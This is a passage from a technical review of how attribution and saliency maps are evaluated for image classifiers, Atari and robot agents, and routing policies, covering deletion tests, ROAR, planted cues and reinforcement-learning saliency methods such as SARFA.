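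The fill can change which attribution map a deletion test favours. For f = 3x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 5), setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 3 and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 5, so a test with a zero fill favours a map that ranks x₂ first, as gradient times input does. If the test instead lowers each erased input by the same amount, x₁ has three times the effect of x₂, and the test favours the plain gradient. Picard and colleagues prove that for linear models, a zero fill makes gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE optimal under deletion, while uniform noise makes the gradient and SmoothGrad optimal. The fill determines whether the test measures contribution or sensitivity, and the test favours methods that compute the same quantity.

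None of the fills tested both removed the information and kept the pictures ordinary. With most fills, the network confidently named a class even when the whole picture was fill. Picard and colleagues propose computing a separate fill for each network, designed to leave the features in its second-to-last layer at zero, and report that it balances the two goals better. This fill makes the test depend on the network in yet another way, though that may be unavoidable if "no information" means no information for that network.

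Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, had already found a similar problem on a smaller scale. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, and compared four attribution methods and an edge detector on all 10,000 test images. They mainly measured the average fall in the predicted class's probability over the first 100 pixels changed. Gradient times input ranked first when they filled pixels with the dataset's average colour, but SHAP ranked first when they used random colours.

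They also removed the lowest-scoring pixels first, which should barely affect the output if the map is good. This test nearly reversed the ranking of the methods. The edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, was among the best, and gradient times input was last. Tomsett and colleagues explain that an edge detector gives low scores to large areas of flat colour, and replacing those with the average colour removes little information. Painting over an entire edge with the average colour doesn't remove the edge either, since it only changes the contrast.

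To see whether different images ranked the methods alike, they used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

The agreement score is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random. The highest score was 0.48, and researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. Without the edge detector, whose place in the ranking was predictable, the highest score was only 0.37.

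Tomsett and colleagues say that one network and one dataset can't establish how removal tests behave in general, only that they can be unreliable. Low agreement between images also matters much less to someone choosing a method for a large dataset than to a clinician with one scan and one map, because an average over 10,000 images can be precise even when the individual results vary a lot.

### Removing pixels and retraining

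Hooker and colleagues' remedy for strange pictures is to make them normal by training on them. They call the procedure ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a network and compute a map for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the top-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
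4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The lower it is, the better the map was at finding informative pixels.

Retraining takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues compared 18 methods and variants on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs. For this and a companion experiment that kept the highest-scoring pixels and erased the rest, they made 540 altered datasets and trained five new ResNet-50s on each.

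The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than random erasure, at every fraction erased and on every dataset, and no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad also failed to beat random erasure. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy gradient before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy gradients. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 and found that accuracy didn't drop for Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation or a version of SHAP until 70% of the pixels were removed.

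If ROAR measured faithfulness, these results would count heavily against some of the most popular methods. But the retrained network is not the one the map was supposed to explain. Hooker and colleagues accept this but defend the test. If accuracy falls, they argue, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. If it doesn't, either the pixels were not useful to the original network or the same information was available elsewhere in the image.

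That last possibility weakens the test on photographs, where neighbouring pixels usually carry similar information. Zhou and colleagues point out that a network might rely entirely on one feature while a retrained network does just as well with another. A map that correctly marked the first feature would then fail ROAR.

Hooker and colleagues' own check on artificial data has a related problem. They generated 16 inputs according to

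x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

where the label says whether z is positive. Only the first four entries of a are non-zero, so only four inputs carry any information about z. The worst possible ranking puts the other 12 first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly under this ranking, which made it look good. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the inputs were gone, which is when the informative ones start to go. They took this as a success for ROAR.

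However, all 16 inputs share the disturbance η, and a linear model can use the 12 "uninformative" inputs to estimate η and subtract it from the other four. If the original model does this, it depends on those 12 inputs, and removing them breaks it. The test without retraining then correctly measures the model's dependence, while ROAR measures a property of the data.

Song, Cha and Seo prove in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) that a map can get a better ROAR result while containing no information about the network. Their construction essentially uses inputs of two random bits, with the label equal to the first. A map marks whichever bit the network supposedly relies on, which is the first for some networks and the second for others. When the map marks the second bit, ROAR erases it, but the retrained network can still predict the label from the first, so the map gets a poor result.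 A rule that always marks the first bit does better on average, although it uses no information about the network.

They also found that the shape of the erased region strongly affects accuracy after retraining. On photographs of 200 bird species, retrained networks reached 71% accuracy when half the pixels were erased at random and 28% when one random rectangle of the same area was erased, though neither pattern depends on the network. Blurring the attribution maps before using them improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, although blurring can't add information about the network. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* also found that smoothing its own maps brought their ROAR result close to Grad-CAM's.

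This may explain some of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both seemed to remove whole objects, while the weaker methods removed pixels spread over the image. So a good ROAR result is evidence that a map covers the object compactly, and a bad one doesn't show that the original network didn't use the pixels the map marked.

### Planting a cue

Researchers have better grounds for saying what an attribution map should mark when they put the cue in the training data themselves. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted every bird in their training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained network identified empty skies and forests with 97% accuracy, so it had learned to use the background. The researchers compared the maps from 15 methods with an ideal map that marked the whole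 background and none of the animal.

For 13 of the methods, the structural similarity (SSIM) to the first ideal map was between 0.44 and 0.70. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which did best under ROAR, scored 0.06 and 0.08. Squaring makes a few large scores dominate, so these two methods' maps probably look dark over most of the background even when their brightest points are in the right place. Every method scored at least 0.78 against a second ideal map, and VarGrad reached 0.98. But the second map was weighted by the method's own scores for the empty background, so a high value partly comes from comparing the method's scores with themselves.

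The same study also planted a different kind of error by flipping the labels of 10% of the training images. The map for a mislabelled image closely resembled the map from a network trained with the right label, with a structural similarity (SSIM) between 0.73 and 0.99. An engineer looking for labelling mistakes would get little help from any of these methods.

Zhou and colleagues question what the background experiment treats as the correct answer. They found that a network trained on those pictures can reach high accuracy from the background alone, from the animal alone, or from both. The 97% result shows that the network can use the background, but it may also use the animal, so a map that highlights some of the animal could be correct.

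Their own design closes this gap by making the cue the only useful information in the images. They started with photographs of two similar bird species and reassigned the labels by coin toss. Then they added a cue, such as a watermark, a blur or a change of hue, to every image with one label and none with the other. Since the birds' appearance no longer helps predict the label, a network that gets far more than half of the test images right must be using the cue. The ideal map covers the whole area where a cue could appear, even in images without one, because a network can also use a cue's absence.

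They measured the share of the total score that falls inside this area F:

share(F) = Σ |sᵢ| over pixels in F / Σ |sᵢ| over all pixels

Of 100 networks, 70 reached an accuracy above 95%. For those networks, close to 100% of the total attribution score should fall inside the areas related to the label, but none of the five methods achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% inside these areas, compared with the 40% that evenly spread scores would have given because the areas covered 40% of the image. The other 31% of SHAP's total fell on pixels that had nothing to do with the label.

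In the methods' defense, near-perfect accuracy doesn't mean that the other pixels have no effect. They may still move the logits a little without changing the answer, and a gradient that reflects this would be correct. This could account for some of the missing 31%, but a user who reads the map as a list of reasons for the decision would still be misled.

More recent studies vary how much the network depends on the cue. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a patch to a growing share of the training images in a task with dogs, ships and cars, then put the same patch on test images of ships. As the patch became more common in training, more of the top-scoring 10% of pixels fell inside it. *Hide and Seek* (2026) added a coloured block, with one colour per class, to between 0% and 100% of the training images, in steps of 10%. It trained a classifier at each level and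 correlated the size of the scores for real image content with how much accuracy the classifier lost when the block was absent.

A graded test is more informative than a test on a single network that relies completely on the cue, but correlation alone is a lenient standard. If the network's reliance on real content fell from 100% to zero while the scores for that content fell only from 0.50 to 0.45, the correlation could still be perfect.

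### False alarms

A method that highlights every watermark would pass most of these tests. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, therefore also tested networks that ignore the cue. They used hand and knee X-rays and dog photographs, and the cues were a hospital tag, a pair of stripes and a blurred background.

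To establish that a network relied on a cue, they added the cue to images from other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the class that went with it. A network that switched more than 85% of the time counted as relying on the cue, and one that switched less than 10% of the time for every cue counted as normal. They then gave both kinds of network images with the tag and compared each map with an ideal map that marked only the tag. These are the average SSIM values:

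| Images | Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | Relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hand X-rays | Ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dogs | Relies on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs | Ignores the tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

All four methods do reasonably well on networks that rely on the tag, and Guided Backpropagation does best. But the maps look much the same for networks that ignore the tag. For the dog photographs, the gradient map came closer to showing that only the tag mattered when the network ignored the tag than when it relied on it. The tag's sharp edges may be enough to give it a high score. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, also found that some methods are more likely than others to give high scores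 to unimportant features.

The figures are similarities, not detection rates, and SSIM tends to be high for maps that are mostly dark. The comparison between the rows is more trustworthy than any single value, and for dogs the rows hardly differ. All the methods had even more trouble showing that a network relied on the blurred background.

### Cues that nobody suspects

An engineer who already suspects that a network relies on the hospital tag hardly needs an attribution map. Zhou and colleagues point out that comparing predictions with and without a suspected cue measures its effect directly, and the 2022 study sorted its networks this way. Attribution is attractive because it might reveal a cue that nobody thought to test.

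Adebayo and colleagues simulated this by comparing maps from the two kinds of network on images without the cue. For hand X-rays with the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, the average SSIM was between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity by their own guideline. But any two separately trained networks may produce different maps, and nothing in these differences indicated a tag. They concluded that the methods don't reveal unknown cues. This comparison was almost guaranteed to lead to that conclusion, because no map can highlight a tag that isn't in the image. In practice, an engineer who looks at enough images will probably find some that contain the cue. LIME exposed the word "Posting" in the atheism classifier using examples that contained it.

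In the 2022 study, SmoothGrad maps made people more doubtful about a network that relied on a cue, but didn't lead them to reject it. The 200 participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier, and half of them were warned about possible cues. The median rating for the network that relied on a cue was 4 when participants saw only its predictions and 3 when they also saw the maps, with or without the warning. The median was as low as 2 only when participants were warned and shown results from TCAV, a method that tests whether a concept chosen by the user affects the output.

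The 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues had found much the same with 54 participants and the planted backgrounds. Participants gave the faulty network a median rating of 2 and a normal network 4 when shown gradient or SmoothGrad maps, but the median was 3 for both networks with Integrated Gradients. Most participants noticed that the maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but many were unsure what to conclude. Participants firmly rejected other kinds of faulty network, mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong.

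*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion and argues that some explanations may be effective for unknown cues. Like the other 2022 study, it compares explanations from networks with and without a planted cue. A difference between the two sets of explanations shows that they contain a usable signal, but an engineer who has only the suspect network can't make the comparison.

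Researchers can also look for patterns across a whole dataset instead of inspecting maps one by one. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides every image into blocks, ranks the blocks by their scores, and uses a statistical test to compare the rankings from three networks. It also describes earlier work that clustered attribution maps to find recurring strategies without specifying a cue in advance. This approach suits a tag that always sits in the same corner better than one that moves around.

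### A computer as an answer key

Planting a cue establishes only one fact about a network. *AttributionLab* (2023) avoids this limitation by using a fully synthetic test environment, but acknowledges that its settings may seem primitive compared with real datasets and the networks trained on them. A method could do well in these settings because the problem is easy.

Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, chose the Atari 2600 because they wanted a system that is complicated but completely known. Researchers use Breakout and other games from this console to train agents. Its processor runs a program from a cartridge, keeps its working data in 128 bytes of memory, and draws the picture line by line as the television beam moves. Engineers can trace every pixel back through the instructions that produced it.

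In a precedent from neuroscience, Jonas and Kording asked in 2017 whether the standard methods for studying brains could explain a microprocessor. The methods found structure that looked meaningful but didn't recover how the chip was organised. Jonas and Kording could not have included gradient-based attribution, because a processor works with discrete bits and its output has no useful gradients.

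Maier and colleagues wrote two new emulators of the console, both of which supply slopes. On 64 games, with a fixed series of joystick actions, both matched an established emulator in every byte of memory and every pixel of every frame.

The slopes come from smooth stand-ins for the console's all-or-nothing steps. Suppose an instruction either continues to address 100 or jumps 20 places to address 120, depending on a flag. The smooth version computes

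address = 100 + 20·g, with g = 1 / (1 + e^(−αz))

where z is 1 if the flag says jump and −1 if it doesn't, and α sets how sharp the switch is. With z = 1 and α = 6, g is about 0.9975 and the address is about 119.95, which is no use to a computer. So the program adds a correction:

result = smooth + constant(exact − smooth)

The correction brings the result to exactly 120, so the console runs as it should. The slope is still that of the smooth version, 20·α·g·(1 − g), or about 0.30, because the program treats the correction as a constant during the backward pass. This slope is called a surrogate gradient.

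The size of those slopes depends on how the designers smooth each step. With α = 20, the slope in the example is less than a millionth, though the console behaves identically. The surrogate gradient therefore can't be used to check whether attribution scores are correct. We can check them instead by running the console with and without the joystick pushed right and comparing the screens.

Maier and colleagues demonstrate this with Space Invaders, where the joystick moves a cannon. The ordinary gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick is zero, because the cannon's position is a whole number and an infinitesimal push doesn't change it. This is correct as a measure of local sensitivity, but it doesn't mean that the joystick has no effect. When they also smoothed the cannon's position, the entire gradient for "right" fell on the cannon. Working backwards from a rightward movement of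 the cannon, they got +35.7 for "right", −35.7 for "left" and zero for "up" and "down", which matches the real controls.

So far this is a demonstration on one control in one game. Maier and colleagues say they have not ranked attribution methods on the console or studied a trained agent, and they describe both as future work. A ranking would still require a choice about what "mattered" means, because even if we know the complete wiring and can predict the result of any change, we still have to decide which changes a score should summarise.

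The console's workings also explain only the console's own output, such as why a cannon appears at a certain place on the screen. The agent that uses the screen to decide how to move the cannon is a separate network with learned weights, and the console can't be used to check explanations of that network.

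## How do the methods fare on agents trained by reinforcement learning?

A photo classifier labels each picture separately, but when a game-playing agent moves its paddle, the move changes the next frame and may not earn points until hundreds of frames later. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) note in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that a delayed reward can influence a decision even when it isn't visible in the current frame. A saliency map of that frame may therefore be accurate and still omit much of the reason for the action. An agent's outputs also don't mean the same thing as class scores, which affects what a map of them can explain.

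### A good state or a good action?

The total reward an agent collects from some moment onwards is its return. Saulières defines two estimates of it. The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a now and follows its policy afterwards. The difference between them is the action's advantage:

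A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

A deep Q-network (DQN) outputs a Q-value for every action, and the agent takes the action with the highest one. Suppose the Q-values for left, right and staying put are 12, 9 and 9. Most of the 12 reflects how well the game is going, and only the margin of 3 explains why the agent goes left. If an experimenter hides the points display and the Q-values fall to 6, 3 and 3, the value for left halves but the margin stays at 3. An attribution map of the Q-value for left will highlight the display, even though it had no effect on the choice.

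If the agent always takes the best action, V(s) equals the highest Q-value, so the chosen action's advantage is always 0. Subtracting the average Q-value from the chosen action's Q-value instead gives 2 both before and after the display disappears.

Explaining the state value alone can reveal even less about the agent. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) shows that Shapley values for a value function bear no relation to the agent's behaviour or performance. Suppose a lamp is red or green with equal probability, and the agent earns a point by going left on red and right on green. A trained agent always earns the point, so the state value is 1 for either colour and the lamp's Shapley value is 0. But the lamp determines every action, and an agent that couldn't see it would earn half a point on average.

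Shapley values for the policy would credit the lamp for the choice of direction, but the same paper points out that they don't measure its contribution to performance. If both directions always earned a point, an agent might still turn left on red, and the lamp would affect its actions but not its score. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) therefore explains an agent's behaviour, outcomes and predictions separately.

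### Blurring one patch at a time

Greydanus and colleagues trained their Atari agents with A3C, an algorithm that learns a policy and a state value as separate outputs, so each can have its own map. To score the pixel at (i, j), they blur the frame around it:

blurred frame = I · (1 − M) + A · M

Here I is the frame, A is a blurred copy of the whole frame, and M is a mask that is close to 1 at (i, j) and fades to 0 a few pixels away. The multiplication is pixel by pixel. If a pixel of the ball has brightness 1 in the frame and 0.2 in the blurred copy, it drops to 0.6 where the mask is 0.5. The policy score is then

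S(i, j) = ½ · Σₐ (uₐ − u′ₐ)²

where uₐ is the logit for action a on the original frame and u′ₐ is the logit after blurring. The score for the state value is half its squared change. Greydanus and colleagues computed a score at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 runs of the network for a frame of 80 by 80.

The method blurs only the current frame and leaves the agent's memory of earlier frames intact. In Pong, the map of an agent about to return the ball highlighted its own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues explained this by the ball's predictable path. But the ball would also get a low score if the agent already had the ball's position in memory. The agent would then depend heavily on the ball, but not on its image in the current frame.

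They looked at memory separately by shrinking the agent's memory values by 1%. In Pong and Breakout, this changed the policy most just before the ball reached the paddle. They acknowledged that the policy might be most sensitive at that moment to disturbances of any kind.

Greydanus and colleagues' strongest evidence for their saliency maps comes from a planted cue. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, which encoded the action that a strong expert agent considered most probable. One group of agents learned to predict the expert's action from these frames, while a control group learned the same task with random values in the hint pixels. After three million frames, every agent scored at or above the human baseline, and the researchers couldn't tell the groups apart by watching them play. But the groups' saliency maps differed clearly in all three games tested.

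The control group makes this a better test than many of those on photographs, because a method that highlights any bright marks at the edge of the screen would have highlighted the hints for both groups. However, the evidence consists of example frames, with no figures for how often the maps were right. The agents also learned by imitation, with a cue that gave away the answer, whereas a cue that an agent picks up by accident while earning rewards will usually be less obvious.

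Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of a hint-reading agent and a control agent playing Breakout. The share who thought the control agent had the more robust strategy was 35.5% without saliency maps and 58.1% with them.

### One action or all of them

The score adds up changes in every action's logit, including actions the agent didn't take. Suppose the logits are (5, 1, 0), so the agent takes the first action, and blurring a patch changes them to (5, 3, 0). The score is ½ · 2² = 2, although the chosen action and its logit haven't changed. The patch still matters somewhat, since the probability of the first action falls from 0.98 to 0.88. But if blurring instead changes (5, 1, 0) to (7, 3, 2), the score is 6 even though every action's probability stays the same. The score can also be too low when two actions are nearly tied. If (2, 1.9, 0) becomes (1.9, 2, 0), the preferred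 action changes but the score is only 0.01.

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, designed SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) to isolate the chosen action. It starts from Q-values and converts them to probabilities with a softmax, which makes each action's share proportional to e raised to its Q-value. The drop in the chosen action's share when a feature is altered is Δp. SARFA then leaves the chosen action out, converts the remaining Q-values to shares in the same way, and measures how much those shares have shifted with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which is 0 if nothing has shifted. The score is

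S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp), with K = 1 / (1 + D)

The SARFA score is the harmonic mean of Δp and K, so it is low if either is low. A feature scores highly if altering it makes the chosen action less attractive without changing how the other actions compare with one another. The appendix to Huber and colleagues' paper gives K as the divergence itself. With that definition, a feature that affected only the chosen action would score 0, although SARFA is meant to give such features high scores.

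Here are both scores for an agent whose outputs start at (5, 1, 0), treating the numbers as logits for the blur method and as Q-values for SARFA:

| Outputs after the change | Half the summed squared change | SARFA |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 3, 0) | 2 | 0.18 |
| (7, 3, 2) | 6 | 0 |
| (2, 1, 0) | 4.5 | 0.47 |

Only the change in the last row directly weakens the agent's preference for the chosen action. SARFA ranks this change first, but the blur method's formula ranks it below a change that does not affect any preference.

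The softmax gives SARFA its own weakness. If all the Q-values in the last row are multiplied by ten, the outputs are (50, 10, 0) before the perturbation and (20, 10, 0) after it. The chosen action's share stays above 0.9999 and its SARFA score is about 0.0001, even though its lead over the next action has shrunk from 40 to 10. This is saturation again, and it makes the scores depend on the units of the reward.

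Puri and colleagues illustrate SARFA with a chess position in which the program Stockfish traps the opponent's rook and queen with a bishop move. Removing White's own queen from the board makes every move worse by about the same amount. Removing a certain black pawn makes a different bishop move more attractive but doesn't affect the one Stockfish played. The older methods highlighted both pieces, while SARFA highlighted neither.

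They also gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 fairly strong players:

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Fall in the chosen action's Q-value | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

The paper describes the maps in the last row as marginally better than no map, but its figures show that they were far worse. The players' success with SARFA is evidence that its maps mark pieces that matter to the solution. It is weaker evidence about how Stockfish chose the move, because a map of the good reasons for a correct move would help a player even if Stockfish had found the move some other way.

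### Five methods on four Atari games

Huber and colleagues ran what they believed was the first computational comparison of how faithful different saliency methods are on such agents. They trained DQN agents on four games, chosen so that the agents would play two well (Breakout and Space Invaders) and two poorly (Frostbite and Ms. Pac-Man). They compared occlusion, RISE, SARFA, the blur method, and LIME with three ways of dividing the frame into patches. Each test used 1,000 states from each game.

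The first test randomised the agents' layers from the output downwards and compared the resulting maps with the originals. Most of the methods did about as well as the best gradient-based methods had done on photographs. LIME's maps stayed similar on one measure, which compares edges, probably because LIME divides the frame into the same patches every time and the patch borders count as edges.

The blur method's maps changed too little at the first step, when only the output layer had random weights. Huber and colleagues tried two modifications to find out why. Painting the circles black instead of blurring them made little difference. Scoring only the chosen action instead of all actions fixed the problem by making the maps depend much more on the output layer.

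A short calculation shows why summing over actions could have this effect. The output layer multiplies the features h from the layer below by a table of weights W. If blurring a patch changes the features by d, the outputs change by Wd and the score is ½‖Wd‖². When W contains independent random weights with mean 0 and variance σ², and there are n actions, the average score is

½ · n · σ² · ‖d‖²

Apart from a constant, this is the size of the change in the lower layers' features, and those layers still have their learned weights. Patches that changed the features a lot before randomisation therefore tend to keep their high scores. The signed change in a single action's output averages 0 under random weights, so a map of that change isn't preserved in the same way.

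The second test was insertion. Huber and colleagues covered the frame with either black or random noise and restored 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the frame. As a measure of how well the maps captured the state value, they recorded the chosen action's Q-value as a fraction of its original value. As a measure of how well the maps captured the choice of action, they recorded its advantage. Higher areas under the curve are better. These are the averages for Ms. Pac-Man, with randomly generated maps for comparison:

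| Output and fill | Occlusion | Blur | SARFA | RISE | Random maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value, black | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
| Q-value, noise | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| Advantage, black | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Advantage, noise | −0.52 | −0.03 | −0.74 | −0.01 | −0.22 |

For the Q-value, occlusion did nearly six times as well as random maps with black fill, but worse than random maps with noise. For the advantage, SARFA went from the best result with black fill to the worst in the table with noise. The three versions of LIME did better than random maps on both black-fill tests and worse on both noise tests.

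The occlusion and SARFA maps in this table were made by covering parts of the frame with black, which favored them when the test also used black. Huber and colleagues checked this by making new maps with grey squares for occlusion and blur for SARFA. Occlusion's Q-value result rose to 2.98 with noise and fell to 0.32 with black, below the score for random maps. SARFA's advantage result rose to 1.12 with noise and fell to 0.23 with black. Uniform noise averages to mid-grey, which may be why occlusion maps made with grey squares scored higher with noise.

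So each map mostly predicted how the agent would respond to the alteration used to produce it. This is still knowledge about the agent, but each fill's relevance depends on the game. Huber and colleagues chose black because it is close to the background colour of most Atari games, so covering an object with black roughly deletes it. In Breakout, which has a black background, that is a reason to prefer the black-fill results when asking what would happen if an object weren't there. The reason is weaker for Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite, which have blue backgrounds.

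Random maps had the largest advantage with noise in both Frostbite (0.40, against 0.38 for the best real method) and Space Invaders (0.89 against 0.87). For random maps in Space Invaders, the standard deviation across states was 4.2, so even with 1,000 independent states the average would be uncertain by about 0.13. None of the methods had a detectable advantage over random maps on this measure, but these figures don't show that random maps are better. With the changed fills, occlusion and SARFA both did better than random maps in these two games, though in Space Invaders the lead was again small compared with the uncertainty.

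The best method also depended on which output was being explained. With black fill, SARFA was best for the advantage in every game except Breakout, where LIME did best on most of the tests. Occlusion was best for the Q-value in Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite. None of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues inspected highlighted the points display, while maps from every other method regularly did. The display is a good indicator of how the game is going but gives little reason to choose one action over another, so the maps could all be accurate about different outputs.

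Huber and colleagues had tuned each method's settings on ten states using the same insertion tests, so the poor results with noise are unlikely to come from carelessly chosen settings. But they excluded settings that took more than three seconds per map, including the best one they found for several methods. The ranking therefore partly reflects speed.

### Equal results, different explanations

*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) studied policies that plan delivery routes for 50 customers. At each step the policy chooses the next customer, subject to constraints such as vehicle capacity and delivery times. Afifi computed attribution maps with the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT for six versions of the policy, which combined three network designs with two ways of handling the constraints.

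A deletion test altered the data of the highest-scoring customer and checked whether the policy's choice changed. Averaged over the six versions, the choice changed about half the time for all three methods, and their results were within 0.02 of each other. But the methods ranked different kinds of information highest. For the attention-based design, the gradient gave about 60% of the total score to capacity and demand, while Integrated Gradients gave the largest share, over 40%, to delivery times. DeepLIFT gave most to information about the route so far. A dispatcher could conclude from one method's scores that the van was nearly full and from another's that a customer's delivery slot was about to close.

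Afifi calls the methods equally faithful despite this disagreement, but the test can't show that they are equally faithful about kinds of information. It alters whole customers, whereas the methods disagree about which facts about a customer matter. Three maps that picked the same customer for three different reasons would get identical results. Altering only the delivery times, or only the demands, would test the claim a dispatcher would read from the map.

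Afifi also repeated the deletion test on policies with random weights:

| Network design | Choice changed, trained | Choice changed, random weights | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.47 | 0.27 | about 1.7 |
| Graph | 0.49 | 0.12 | about 4.2 |
| Graph with specialised sub-networks | 0.47 | 0.14 | about 3.5 |

Afifi concludes that part of the attention design's map reflects its architecture rather than what it learned. It seems at least as likely that the ratio reflects near-ties in the random policy more than the trained policy's map. A policy with random weights may have almost no preference between customers, so a tiny change is enough to alter its choice. In the random attention policy, altering the top customer lowered the log-probability of the chosen action by only 0.01 on average, compared with 6.18 after training.

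Afifi explains both the chosen action's logit and its margin over the best alternative. The margin addresses the mixing of state and action because anything that raises both logits equally cancels out, just as the quality of the state cancels out in the difference between two Q-values.

### Maps collected throughout training

Most studies inspect a few frames from a finished agent. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) track scores as training proceeds. They add up the scores within each object, such as the ball or the bricks, and average them over the same 50 frames each time. They call an object's share of the total "attention", though they compute it mainly with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Because the frames are fixed, any change in the shares must come from the weights. Picture features that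 distort the scores, such as a large object with strong edges, would affect every comparison in much the same way.

One comparison in Breakout used four learning algorithms with identical network designs. Early in training, before game scores improved much, attribution shifted from the bricks to the ball and paddle in all of the agents. By the end, DQN and its relative QR-DQN had about 60% of the attribution on the bricks, while A2C and PPO had about 20%. QR-DQN earned about as many points as A2C and PPO, so its reliance on the bricks, if real, would not have shown in its performance.

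Beylier and colleagues tested that reliance by changing the bricks' colour, and measured the relative change in points,

Δr = (points after the change − points before) / points before

For DQN and QR-DQN it approached −1, near-total failure, but for A2C and PPO it stayed near 0. Changing a similar number of pixels in the points display and the wall above the bricks affected none of these agents. The difference in the maps also appeared with the gradient, SmoothGrad and a method that alters the input.

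This is better evidence than most for a claim based on saliency, because the maps predicted which agents would fail and the control change rules out general fragility. However, the comparison is between two pairs of related algorithms that differ in more than their maps. It supports using the summed scores to compare agents, but provides little evidence about whether any single frame's map is right.

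In a second experiment, Pong had an extra ball. Agents that earned nothing for hitting it still gave it part of their total attribution score and still sometimes went after it. When 20 agents of each kind had to choose between the balls in 100 trials, they mostly chose the one with the larger share of the attribution score, and swapping the balls' colours didn't change this.

### Robots, and effects that come later

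A robot can recover from a bad movement, or a small early error can ruin the task a minute later. An input's effect on the next action therefore may not show how much it mattered to the outcome. *IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) tested this on 30 simulated tasks with a policy that takes camera images, the robot's joint positions and a written instruction. They divided each task into phases and treated each type of input in each phase as one block. To score the blocks, they replaced some of them, reran the whole task, and recorded whether the robot succeeded. The scores are Shapley values estimated from 128 random orderings.

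They then compared this ranking with simpler ones. The removal column measures how much success was lost after replacing the top one to five blocks, and the other column measures how much those blocks achieved on their own. Higher is better in both:

| Ranking by | Removal | Top blocks alone |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values from complete runs | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Complete runs, replacing one block at a time | 0.780 | 0.017 |
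| Immediate change in the action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Chance | 0.278 | 0.005 |

Ranking by the immediate change in the action does much better than chance, so a frame-by-frame map has some use for a robot, though, as expected, it misses some of what the task depends on. The Shapley ranking has an advantage because its scores come from the same replacements and the same measure of success as the test. It is also coarse and takes a lot of computation. Five phases and four types of input make 20 blocks, which means 128 × 21 = 2,688 simulated runs for one task, and the result doesn't show which part of the image matters.

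The same study found that redundancy can extend over time. Among pairs of blocks that appeared to overlap, replacing the earlier block raised the later block's average contribution to success from 0.025 to 0.082. Replacing only one block of a pair would therefore understate its importance, as with the two cues for the ball's position, which could substitute for each other.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, tested whether attribution maps can predict failure. They blurred random parts of a robot's camera images, scored each region by the average squared change in the action when it was blurred, and measured what share of the top-scoring regions was irrelevant background. Across 41 tasks, the success rate tended to be lower when this share was higher (a correlation of −0.77). However, they tried five cut-offs, and this figure comes from the one that gave the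 strongest correlation. The tasks also ranged from familiar to entirely new, and unfamiliar scenes could both lower the success rate and make the policy respond more to the background.

In navigation, the evidence for an action may be in an earlier view, as when a robot stops at a television it saw a moment ago. Yao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Navigation Decisions*, found that existing methods gave similar maps for different stages of an instruction. They proposed a method that gives more weight to earlier views from the current stage, and tested it by masking the top-scoring regions:

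corrected drop = drop from masking the top regions − average drop from random masks

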